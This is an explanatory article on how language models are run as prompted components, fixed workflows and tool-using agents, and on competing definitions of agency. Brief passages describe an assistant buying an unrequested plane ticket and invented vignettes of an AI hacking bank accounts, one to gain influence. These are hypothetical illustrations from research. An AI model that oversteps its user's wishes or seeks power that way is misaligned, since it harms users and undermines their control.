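# Agentic and non-agentic uses of language models

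## How a language model is called, given tools and run in a loop

A large language model, or LLM, is a program that takes text as input and produces text as output, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. People use these models in different ways. A person can type a question and read the answer. A company can write a program that sorts its incoming email, using a model only to identify each message's topic while ordinary code decides everything else. A model used for one bounded job like this is a *prompted component*. A developer can also give a model a goal and some means of acting, such as a web browser or a command line. Software then calls the model repeatedly, carrying out the step each output specifies, until an output specifies no further step. Most engineers now call this last kind of system an *AI agent*. Many people use "agentic" more loosely, to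 include programs that make several model calls in an order fixed by a programmer.

The same model can be used in all of these. They differ in the software around the model, and the differences are easier to see once you know what a single call does.

### A single call

A program calls a model by sending it a piece of text, the *prompt*. Software cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The model uses these tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. It then turns the new tokens back into readable text, which it returns as the reply. Even a single call therefore contains a loop, but no outside information enters it while it runs.

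The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes a model call as f(p) → a, where f is the model, p the prompt and a the answer. A model usually isn't strictly a function, because random draws can change its answer to the same prompt. But the notation correctly shows that the model keeps no memory between calls. A call leaves the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) unchanged, and the next call starts only from its own prompt.

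Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because the software resends all of it with every new message. *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example in which the first request contains only the words "Hello, Claude" and comes to 12 tokens. A later request contains that greeting, the model's reply and a new question, and comes to 30. Programmers can insert replies that the model never gave, because it has no record of what it said. Anthropic is testing an option that stores the conversation on its servers so that programmers don't have to resend it, but this doesn't give the model a memory.

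Everything the model can take into account in one call has to fit in its *context window*. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens this to a working memory, as opposed to the text the model learned from in training. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far, the descriptions of any tools, whatever those tools have returned, and the reply itself, including any intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's current models have room for a million tokens, or several long novels, and some older ones have room for 200,000. Accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot, so what a developer puts in matters as well as how much will fit.

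### Tool calls

A model that only produces text can draft an email but can't send it. It also can't report today's weather or the details of a customer's order unless the prompt already contains them. To let the model do these things, the developer adds a list of tools to the prompt, with a name, a description and the inputs for each one. The model can then reply with a *tool call* instead of ordinary prose. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its inputs.

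Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The surrounding software reads the model's request, performs the operation and puts the result into the next prompt. The model receives only the tool's description and the result, not the tool's code. Because the software carries out each request, the developer can have it refuse one or ask a person for permission first.

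Anthropic publishes fixed tool formats for a few common jobs, such as running commands and editing files, and has trained its models on thousands of successful runs that used them. Anthropic says the models call these tools more reliably, and recover from errors better, than they do with custom tools for the same jobs.

Sometimes the developer's program plays no part in running a tool. Anthropic's servers run the web search tool, for example, and can perform several searches for a single request before sending a reply. The reply includes a record of the searches and their results.

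### The agent loop and the fixed chain

Put the call and the tool together, repeat, and the result is the *agent loop*:

```
history = instructions + tool_list + task
repeat at most max_steps times:
    reply = model(history)
    history = history + reply
    if reply has no tool call: return reply
    result = run_tool(reply.tool_call)
    history = history + result
return "step limit reached"
```

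For comparison, here is a chain of three fixed calls, adapted from an example in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*:

```
outline = model("Write an outline for this document: " + task)
checked = model("Correct this outline against our criteria: " + outline)
text    = model("Write the document from this outline: " + checked)
```

The chain's code fixes in advance that there will be three calls and in what order. The loop's eight lines could be used to fix a bug or plan a holiday, and they don't specify which tools will run or how often. That depends on the text the model produces as the loop runs. The model "chooses" a step only in the sense that its output names the step and the software carries it out. The programmer still writes the instructions, decides which tools exist and sets the limit on steps.

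*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a real case involving Codex, OpenAI's software agent, which runs on a programmer's own computer. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. Codex puts the request in a prompt that also includes general instructions, the list of tools, the rules on which files the agent may change and the name of the folder it is working in, then sends the prompt to the model. The model's first output contains some reasoning and a tool call to run the command that prints the README. Codex runs the command, adds the contents of the file to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until an output has no tool call and instead contains a message for the user, such as "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture". The user can then reply, perhaps to say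 that the diagram is missing something, and the whole history goes into the prompt for the next turn.

Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the loop has to resend a growing history at every step. If the opening prompt has p tokens and every round adds k more, n calls send a total of np + kn(n−1)/2 tokens, so for long runs the total grows with the square of the number of calls. With an opening prompt of 5,000 tokens, 1,000 more per round and 50 calls, the last prompt is 54,000 tokens long, but the run sends 1,475,000 tokens in total.

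Providers reduce this problem by *caching*, or storing, the computation for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed. Bolin explains that the stored computation can be reused only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Codex therefore adds new information at the end and leaves earlier text unchanged where it can. Even reordering the tool list can prevent this reuse. Caching reduces the computation needed to process the tokens, but not the space they take up. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called *compaction*. This lets the run continue, but some details from early steps may be lost.

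The *harness* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the instructions, the tools, the limits, and the rules for what stays in the history. Some engineers call it a "scaffold". van Duijn and colleagues write the relationship as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. In *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, Grootendorst (2026) describes a small one, of about 600 lines, that he and a co-author wrote for teaching. He also compares four larger harnesses, one deliberately minimal and another connected to more than 30 chat channels, and points out that the same model inside each of them makes four different agents. A test score for an agent is therefore a score for the model and harness together.

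The full record of one run, with the reasoning, tool calls and results in order, is its *trajectory*. This is different from the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. Its trajectory may end with the agent saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The eight lines above don't check the outcome. The loop stops when an output has no tool call, whether or not the work is finished.

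Trajectories also differ from run to run, because the random draws in each call can change what the agent does next, and an early mistake can affect every later step. Testers therefore repeat each task several times. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

### Open-ended tasks

Whether running a model with tools in a loop is worth the trouble depends partly on the task. A task is *open-ended* if nobody can list or count its steps before work begins. Writing marketing copy and then translating it into another language is not open-ended, because it takes two calls in an order that is obvious in advance. Reorganizing the part of a program that handles logins, and updating the tests to match, is open-ended because the next file to change may not be known until a test fails. Anthropic uses that request as an example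 of one that can take dozens of tool calls, with the model adjusting after each result.

Whether a use is agentic depends mostly on whether the steps can be fixed in advance, and little on how many there are. Translating 500 product descriptions takes 500 calls, but a programmer can specify them all beforehand with a simple loop. Looking for the cause of a crash might take only four steps, but the later steps depend on the results of the earlier ones.

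### From prompts to agents

Agents became common very recently, though most of their components are a few years older. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a large model could do a new task from a description and a few examples in the prompt. For a while, using a language model well mostly meant writing good prompts. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more reasoning problems when the examples in the prompt spelled out the intermediate steps. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that another group then got a significant improvement just by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step".

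Developers then began to chain calls, using the output of one prompt as input to another. LangChain, a software library for building such chains, appeared in October 2022. Tool use was developing at about the same time. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web before answering. ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, followed in October 2022. In June 2023 OpenAI added tool calls to its programming interface under the name "function calling", so developers no longer had to extract the model's requests from free-form text.

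In spring 2023, within weeks of the release of GPT-4, Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT and Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, two of the first autonomous agents. Both programs took a goal in plain English, had the model write a list of tasks and worked through the list in a loop. They attracted a lot of public attention but were unreliable, and many people who tried them saw a run repeat itself or drift from the goal.

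In December 2024 Anthropic was still advising developers to find the simplest solution that works, which might mean not building an agentic system at all. It had just introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. By January 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had counted more than 1,200 published tool servers on that standard that could make payments, up from 46 a year earlier.

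Agentic use spread first in coding. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that its number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. The paper's data come from OpenAI, where nearly everyone uses Codex, and it describes adoption elsewhere as lower and more uneven. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

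OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that agents accounted for 19% of the tokens its customers sent in December 2025 and 79% by November 2026. These figures cover only one platform, and agents' share of tasks could easily be much smaller than their share of tokens, because a loop sends the same history again at every step. Even so, people now routinely run models in a loop, often for work that a fixed chain of calls could also do. Each call works the same way in both setups, and the model may well be the same too, but in a loop the model picks the next step instead of the programmer.

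## What it means to call an AI system an agent

Engineers who build on language models mostly call a system an agent when the model chooses what the system does next. AI researchers were using the word long before language models existed, for things such as thermostats, chess programs and robots. Philosophers have used it for even longer, usually for people and animals. These uses only partly overlap, so whether a program is an agent often depends on whose definition you use.

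### Definitions from the 1990s

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, reported the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. They thought people could build useful systems without agreeing on what "agent" meant, but worried that the word might become meaningless. So they separated a weak sense of "agent" from a stronger one.

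An agent in the weak sense is a computer system with four properties: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Autonomy means that it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means that it exchanges messages with other agents or with people. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes. Pro-activeness means that it also takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. None of this requires a mind, and Wooldridge and Jennings compared such an agent to a background process on a Unix computer. An agent in the strong sense has all four properties, and its builders also describe or design it in terms normally reserved for humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

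The weak sense of "agent" prevailed. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, observe that AI researchers inherited it with a focus on autonomy and goals. They think those two properties can't support everything people want to use the concept for.

Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, also from 1995, defines an agent even more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This covers nearly every program with an input and an output. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposes a definition meant to exclude some programs. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, and that senses and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, with its actions affecting what it senses later. A program that converts a photograph from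 one format to another doesn't meet this definition, because the file it writes has no effect on what it reads next.

Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat meets their definition and treated it as a very simple agent. It senses the temperature and switches on the heater, which changes the temperature it senses next. The requirement that an agent pursue its "own agenda" fits awkwardly, since a person chose the temperature.

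### Agency as a matter of degree

After language models began to use tools, several groups stopped trying to divide programs into agents and non-agents, and instead proposed dimensions along which a system can be more or less agentic.

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, each a matter of degree. Underspecification means the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it. Directness of impact means its actions affect the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness means it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a measurable objective. Long-term planning means its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions about the distant future. They give the example of a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries,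 picks the papers, reads them and writes the text, while a more agentic system can produce the review given only the topic.

Directness of impact matters especially to people who study harm. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that the model wrote, whereas an agentic system can break into a website itself.

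Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. They describe many factory robots as autonomous but without agency, since the robots work for long periods without an operator, but only inside the factory and only on the product. This is stricter than their own scale implies. A welding robot affects the world directly and works towards a measurable result, so it should score low overall rather than zero. It mainly lacks freedom in how to do the job.

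Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, use the word "agenticness" for how well a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They split this into four components:

- Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions into those two subjects.
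- Environmental complexity is higher for a program that plays every board game expertly than for one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is the ability to deal with the unexpected, which human customer-service staff do better than a rule-based phone menu.
- Independent execution is the ability to reach goals reliably with little human help.

They saw no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4. They also counted Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as an earlier agentic system.

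Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven earlier definitions and draw four dimensions from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each runs from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it can affect the outside world only through people, and 3 if it acts on physical things. They scored four systems:

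| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores can't sensibly be added up. The car has the most autonomy and can do the most damage, but ChatGPT-3.5 can handle a wider range of tasks. The scores also describe a model in a particular setting, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and environment. This fits the earlier point that a model in a different harness is a different agent.

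Accounts that treat agency as a matter of degree differ on which properties to measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality one of the core properties of an agent. Shavit and colleagues call it conceptually distinct from agenticness, although their measure of goal complexity partly depends on the range of a system's goals. A superb chess program is therefore less agentic on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account because it is narrow, but it is less clear whether narrowness should count against it on Shavit and colleagues' account.

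*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that the important difference between agents and other programs is how their actions are determined. Foster's example is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a desired state. The operator has several of the usual marks of agency, since it runs continuously, acts without prompting and pursues an objective. But a developer specified in advance how it should correct each fault. In Foster's terms, the operator executes a policy, while a language-model agent generates one. Given a goal in plain English, the agent puts together a new course of action to meet it. Foster concedes that the contrast isn't clean, because a trained model is itself a fixed function and older learning programs could also surprise their designers. Still, the distinction explains why an operator that runs for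 years can seem less like an agent than a model that spends ten minutes looking for a bug.

### Intentions, and tests that do without them

Philosophers usually require more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and the standard conception explains action in terms of intention. The standard theory explains intention in terms of the agent's mental states causing the action. For example, your desire for coffee and your belief that there is some in the cup cause you to reach for it. On this view, a language model is an agent only if something in it counts as a belief or desire and causes its output in the right way. Philosophers disagree about whether any language model meets this condition.

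Wilson and colleagues want to keep most of this account. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, they require an agent's actions to be intentional, rational and explainable by its mental states. They propose building systems whose "beliefs" and "preferences" are explicit probabilities, so that an observer can trace an action back to them. Such systems would be a different kind of AI, so the proposal doesn't settle how the account applies to a language model, whose parts nobody has labelled as beliefs or preferences.

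The standard account also has trouble with some cases that don't involve computers. Someone who jumps up to dance when the music starts, or catches a falling glass by reflex, seems to act without any prior intention. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that requiring beliefs and desires excludes most animals. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, drop mental states and look for interaction with an environment, operation without direct control, adaptation and goal-guided behaviour. They judge that large models meet these conditions more fully than earlier kinds of AI.

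Another way around the problem is to ask whether you can predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, rather than look for beliefs inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. But you can take this stance towards almost anything. Wooldridge and Jennings quote an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because we understand the mechanism and have a simpler description. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

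By that standard, there is a good case for calling a coding agent an agent. You can know exactly how a model turns tokens into probabilities and still have no practical way to calculate which file it will open next, but you can make a decent guess by assuming it is trying to make the failing test pass. The drawback of the standard is that whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on the observer, and the answer could change if someone found a simple mechanical description that predicted the system's behavior just as well.

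*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that depends less on how the system is described. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it was heading with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The chance of getting the cheese is

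```
heading right:  pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70
heading left:   p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.30
difference:     (2p − 1)(2q − 1)    = 0.40
```

A mouse that wants cheese should head right. If the cheese is moved so that q falls to 0.1, the difference becomes −0.40 and the mouse should head left. The same happens if q stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that p falls to 0.25. A mouse that learns about the change and switches direction is an agent, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right is not, even though the two behave identically before the cheese moves. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They change how parts of a system work, see which decision rules change in response, and infer from the pattern where the agents are and what they are pursuing.

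A thermostat no longer counts as an agent under this definition. If its heater were replaced with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs that learn by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts.

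A language model's parameters don't change while people use it either, which suggests that the model alone doesn't meet the definition. But in an agent loop, the results of each action go back into the prompt. If a command that used to list files starts to return an error, the next output will often be a different command. The behaviour within the run has changed, but the function from histories to outputs is the same as before. Whether the system meets the definition depends on which of these you call the policy.

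In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of problem is unavoidable. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to pursue it. They argue that an observer has to choose something before applying each condition.

The boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how you describe them. When a person explores a room with a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the room. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables you include in your model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Goals are even harder to pin down, because any behaviour is consistent with some goal. You can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. A policy that always gives the same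 output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the policy itself has to change. People disagree about whether a language model in a loop is an agent because they make this last choice differently.

Abel and colleagues call the whole set of choices a reference frame and conclude that a system has agency only relative to one. They give a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition and proof for later. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, since a person's purpose can justify a choice. Someone deciding whether to let a coding agent run commands on a company server has good reason to draw the boundary around the model and the harness together, because the harness runs the commands. Someone studying what training put into the model has good reason to draw it around the model alone. Abel and colleagues come close to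 this view when they suggest Dennett's idea of usefulness as one possible way to choose a frame.

### Whose goals are they?

People who agree that a coding agent pursues a goal can still disagree about whether the goal belongs to the agent or only to its user.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that an agent is something that things can be up to. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, though not whether it sheds hair. It isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores. They contrast systems that are merely self-driven with systems whose behaviour is authentic. A robotic laboratory that devises and runs its own experiments can keep going for a long time without help, but people have still prescribed what it does. Authentic behaviour comes from what this particular individual has experienced and learned. The condition doesn't demand life or consciousness, so a machine could meet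 it. Its actions and goals would have to depend on its history, on the ways in which it can act and on its surroundings, and would have to change these in turn.

They concluded that the language models of 2024 weren't agents, but thought that combining tools with a system for memory and reflection might produce one. Systems with tools and a running history are now common. This narrows the gap between language models and agents, although a history that lasts for only one run provides little of an individual past.

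Wilson and colleagues set a stricter condition. They say that an action performed on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to that person's beliefs and desires. A coding agent that fixes a bug on request fails this condition, but so does a human programmer who fixes a bug because a manager said to.

Chan and colleagues take their concept of agency from economics, where an agent is someone who acts for another. In principal–agent theory, a principal delegates a task without saying how to do it, and the agent may have different information and different incentives. Acting for someone else is then the normal case, though it can still go wrong. Shavit and colleagues likewise assume that people define the goals, and they treat self-motivation as a separate matter. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention systems that generate their own goals without limit only at the top of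 their scale of goal complexity, above every system they scored.

Separating the original goal from the steps towards it resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to stop a program from crashing. The user doesn't ask it to find out which recent change caused the crash, or to write a test that reproduces it. Those subgoals come from the model's output, and they can be bad. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user never chose and wouldn't have wanted.

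The remaining question is what makes a goal a system's own. If a goal is your own only when nothing outside you put it there, then hunger isn't your own goal, because evolution put it there. If the goal only has to steer your behaviour from step to step and persist through setbacks, then a coding agent has its own goal for as long as the run lasts. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an individual history, a condition weaker than the first and stricter than the second. It is the most interesting of the conditions, because it excludes most present systems without making agency impossible for machines.

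Ordinary people may care less about this than philosophers do. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people one of three short stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In one, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In another, the user asks only for money and the AI picks the method. In the last, the AI picks both the goal and the method, having worked out that money would increase its influence. Participants rated how far each party caused the losses, from 0 to 100:

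| Who chose what | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80 | 51 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 |

Participants' judgments changed substantially when the AI chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. In another experiment, which split the AI into a language model and an agentic component, participants judged the agentic component to be more causal. Participants were answering blame-like questions about invented stories in which the method was always a crime, so we can't learn from their judgments what agency is. The results do suggest that letting a system choose the method is enough to change how people see it, even when its user chooses the goal.

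### Autonomy as permission and as ability

"Autonomy" appears in nearly all these definitions, but it has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean permission, or how little people intervene, and it can mean ability, or how much the system can get done if nobody intervenes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses roughly the first meaning, treating autonomy as something developers calibrate to suit the use and the experience they want users to have.

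What an AI system is able to do without supervision often differs from what it is permitted to do. A coding agent that stops to ask before every command may be able to finish the task without asking. Auto-GPT had a good deal of permission to act on its own in 2023, but it often repeated the same steps.

Scales of autonomy tend to mix rules about supervision with claims about skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt theirs from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. At level 2 a person "must remain engaged", while at level 5 the system "is able to perform all tasks" alone. Wilson and colleagues object to any single scale, since a robot can be highly autonomous on a tidy factory floor but not in a crowded public space, or can navigate by itself but depend on people to tell it where to go.

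Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define autonomy purely as ability, in a way that gives a number. They take the record of an agent's run and group its clicks and commands into meaningful steps, such as changing the fonts in a document. The complexity k of a task is the number of the smallest such steps it contains. SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity k, and H is a success rate that the user considers good enough. Then

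```
autonomy = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H
```

An agent's autonomy depends on how much failure you can accept. For example, an agent that succeeds in tests on 95% of one-step tasks, 85% of three-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks has an autonomy of 3 if you require an 80% success rate and 6 if you require only 50%.

Wang and colleagues applied this to recorded runs from tests of agents. Even in software engineering, one of the areas where agents did best, success fell sharply as tasks grew more complex. Outside computing, business and office work, the tests contained too few tasks of more than six steps to show much about autonomy. Wang and colleagues suggest using the curve to decide what to delegate. If an agent would succeed less than 80% of the time on a whole machine-learning algorithm, for example, a user could give it one part at a time.

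The method counts steps but ignores how much they depend on one another and how much the environment changes during the work. Taking the largest k can also hide failures on easier tasks. This is a practical concern, because Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled to find information and coordinate with others, particularly on the simpler tasks. Their runs also used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the approach is now more useful than the particular levels.

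### Five cases

The table applies five of the definitions to a thermostat, a chess engine, a chatbot that answers one question, a fixed document pipeline that outlines, checks and writes, and a coding agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat themselves, as do Franklin and Graesser. Most of the other verdicts apply the definitions' wording to new cases, and some are debatable.

| | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak sense | Franklin and Graesser | Chan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Standard philosophical account |
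|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: no social ability, no initiative | Yes | Low: acts directly, but in a prescribed way | No, unless you include its design process | No |
| Chess engine | Partly: little social ability | Yes, during a game | Mixed: plans towards a goal, with little direct impact | Only if it can take in changed rules | No |
| Chatbot, one question | No: no initiative | No: its reply doesn't affect what it senses later | Low: a person has to act on the reply | No | Disputed |
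| Document pipeline | No: no initiative | No: same reason as the chatbot | Low: code prescribes the steps | No | Disputed |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, if a user's goal can be its agenda | High on all four | Yes within a run, no for the model alone | Disputed |

A thermostat fits Franklin and Graesser's account of agency well because they care most about feedback, and a thermostat is little more than a feedback device. But it is a poor fit for Chan and colleagues' account because it can respond to a cold room in only one way.

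The chess engine is the hardest row to fill in. It finds moves that no programmer thought of, so it has freedom in how to win, but only within chess. If the knight's moves change and the engine isn't updated, it will keep planning with the old rules. But if the engine takes the rules as an input, it will play differently when given the new ones, much as the mouse changes its behavior when it learns where the cheese has gone.

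The last three rows could all use the same model. They get the same verdict under the standard account because it depends on whether the model has beliefs and intentions, and changing the software around the model is unlikely to settle that. The other definitions concern the whole system, so they separate the coding agent, which reads the results of its actions, from the chatbot and the pipeline, which, as described here, never do.

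Feedback alone, however, doesn't make the pipeline resemble the coding agent. If the pipeline runs every night on a folder that includes the documents it wrote the night before, its output affects what it reads later, so it comes much closer to meeting Franklin and Graesser's definition. But it still makes the same three calls in the same order, whatever is in the folder.

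## Who chooses the next step: fixed workflows and agents

Engineers usually distinguish the document pipeline from the coding agent by who chooses the next step. In December 2024 Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic published two widely cited definitions based on this distinction. They call both kinds of program agentic systems. In a *workflow*, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an *agent* the model directs its own process and tool use as the work goes on.

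In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on a shorter definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had avoided the word for years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. He once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter, and a model sorted them into 13 groups. "Tools in a loop" refers to the agent loop, and "to achieve a goal" means that the loop has a stopping condition. He decided against adding that a user sets the goal, because in some systems one model sets the goal for another.

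The two definitions cover mostly the same systems. Both differ from a looser one that Willison attributes to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who describes agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently". A fixed pipeline that runs unattended every night fits Altman's definition but not the other two, because the model in it chooses none of the steps. The engineering definitions depend on control flow, the order in which a system's steps run, rather than on supervision.

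### The distinction in symbols

Let h be the history of a run so far: the task, everything the model has written and every result the tools have returned. In a workflow, people write a rule g before the run starts, and the program applies g to the history to find the next step. The model only fills in the content of that step, such as an outline or a summary. In an agent, the next step comes from the model. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe an agent by its policy π, which gives a probability for each possible action given the history. So:

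```
workflow:  next step = g(h)
agent:     next step drawn from π( · | h)
```

An agent can choose to stop, whereas a workflow stops when g ends the run. The model may reason at length within a single call in a workflow, but this affects which steps follow only if g depends on the model's answer.

Sometimes g depends on the model's own output, which is part of the history, so the line is less sharp than the symbols suggest. For example, a program can send a customer's message to the refunds branch whenever the model has labelled it "refund". An agent loop follows a similar rule, carrying out any tool call in the model's reply and stopping if there isn't one. Both systems combine a rule that people wrote with text that a model produced, but they differ in how much the rule leaves the model to decide.

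An agent can usually take many more paths than a fixed workflow. A chain of three calls has one possible path, and a program that sends each message down one of four branches has four. An agent with four tools and a limit of 20 tool calls can use them in (4²¹ − 1)/3 different sequences, or about 1.5 trillion. That count doesn't include the different inputs each tool could receive. If one of the tools runs commands on a computer, even a single step could do too many things to list usefully.

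*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes use of this difference by treating a workflow as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as model calls, tools, loops and pauses for human approval, and the edges pass data and control between them. The developer fixes the graph when writing the program, so software can extract it from the source code without running anything. Someone can then trace the paths to check whether a payment could ever go out before a manager approves it. An agent's source code gives a much less useful graph, in which any tool can follow any other. To get the same assurance with an agent, a developer has to build the approval check into the payment tool.

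*Workflow vs. Agent*, an essay on the AI platform Hugging Face, proposes a similar test. A system is scripted if all its branches and stopping conditions can be known in advance, even when it has several model "roles" that retry their work and vote on the result. Both kinds of system can have loops, so the presence of a loop doesn't show which kind a system is.

### One failing test, three ways

Suppose a shop's software includes a test that creates three orders in March and checks that the monthly report counts all of them. The test now fails because the report counts only two. Two days ago, a programmer changed the function that reads dates in `dates.py` so that it converts every time to UTC, the international standard. One of the test's orders, placed in New York at 9 pm on 31 March, now counts as an April order. The developer who sees the failure doesn't know about this change.

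The simplest approach is a single prompt:

| Step | Result | Who chose the step |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the error, the test and the report function into a prompt | | Developer |
| Reply | Either the report leaves out the last day of the month, or the third order has the wrong date | Developer, by asking |
| End after one reply | | Program |

This is a sensible answer. The model can't say which explanation is right, because the prompt doesn't contain the code that reads dates.

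A team that deals with many failing tests might write a workflow for them:

| Step | Result | Who chose the step |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test | Two orders instead of three | Program |
| Load the files that the error mentions | The test and `report.py` | Program |
| Ask the model for the likeliest cause | The third order probably has the wrong date | Program |
| Load the last five changes to those files | Nothing to do with dates | Program |
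| Ask the model for a final explanation | Probably a fault in the code that reads dates, unconfirmed | Program |
| End | | Program |

The model made both judgments well. But the cause is in `dates.py`, and no step opens that file, so the run ends without finding it.

An agent gets the same task with four tools, for searching, reading files, editing them and running commands:

| Step | Result | Who chose the step |
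|---|---|---|
| Run the test | Two orders instead of three | Model |
| Read `report.py` | The date range includes 31 March | Model |
| Search for the function that reads dates | It is in `dates.py` | Model |
| List recent changes to `dates.py` | A change two days ago converts times to UTC | Model |
| Run the function on the third order | It returns 1 April | Model |
| Stop and explain the cause | | Model |

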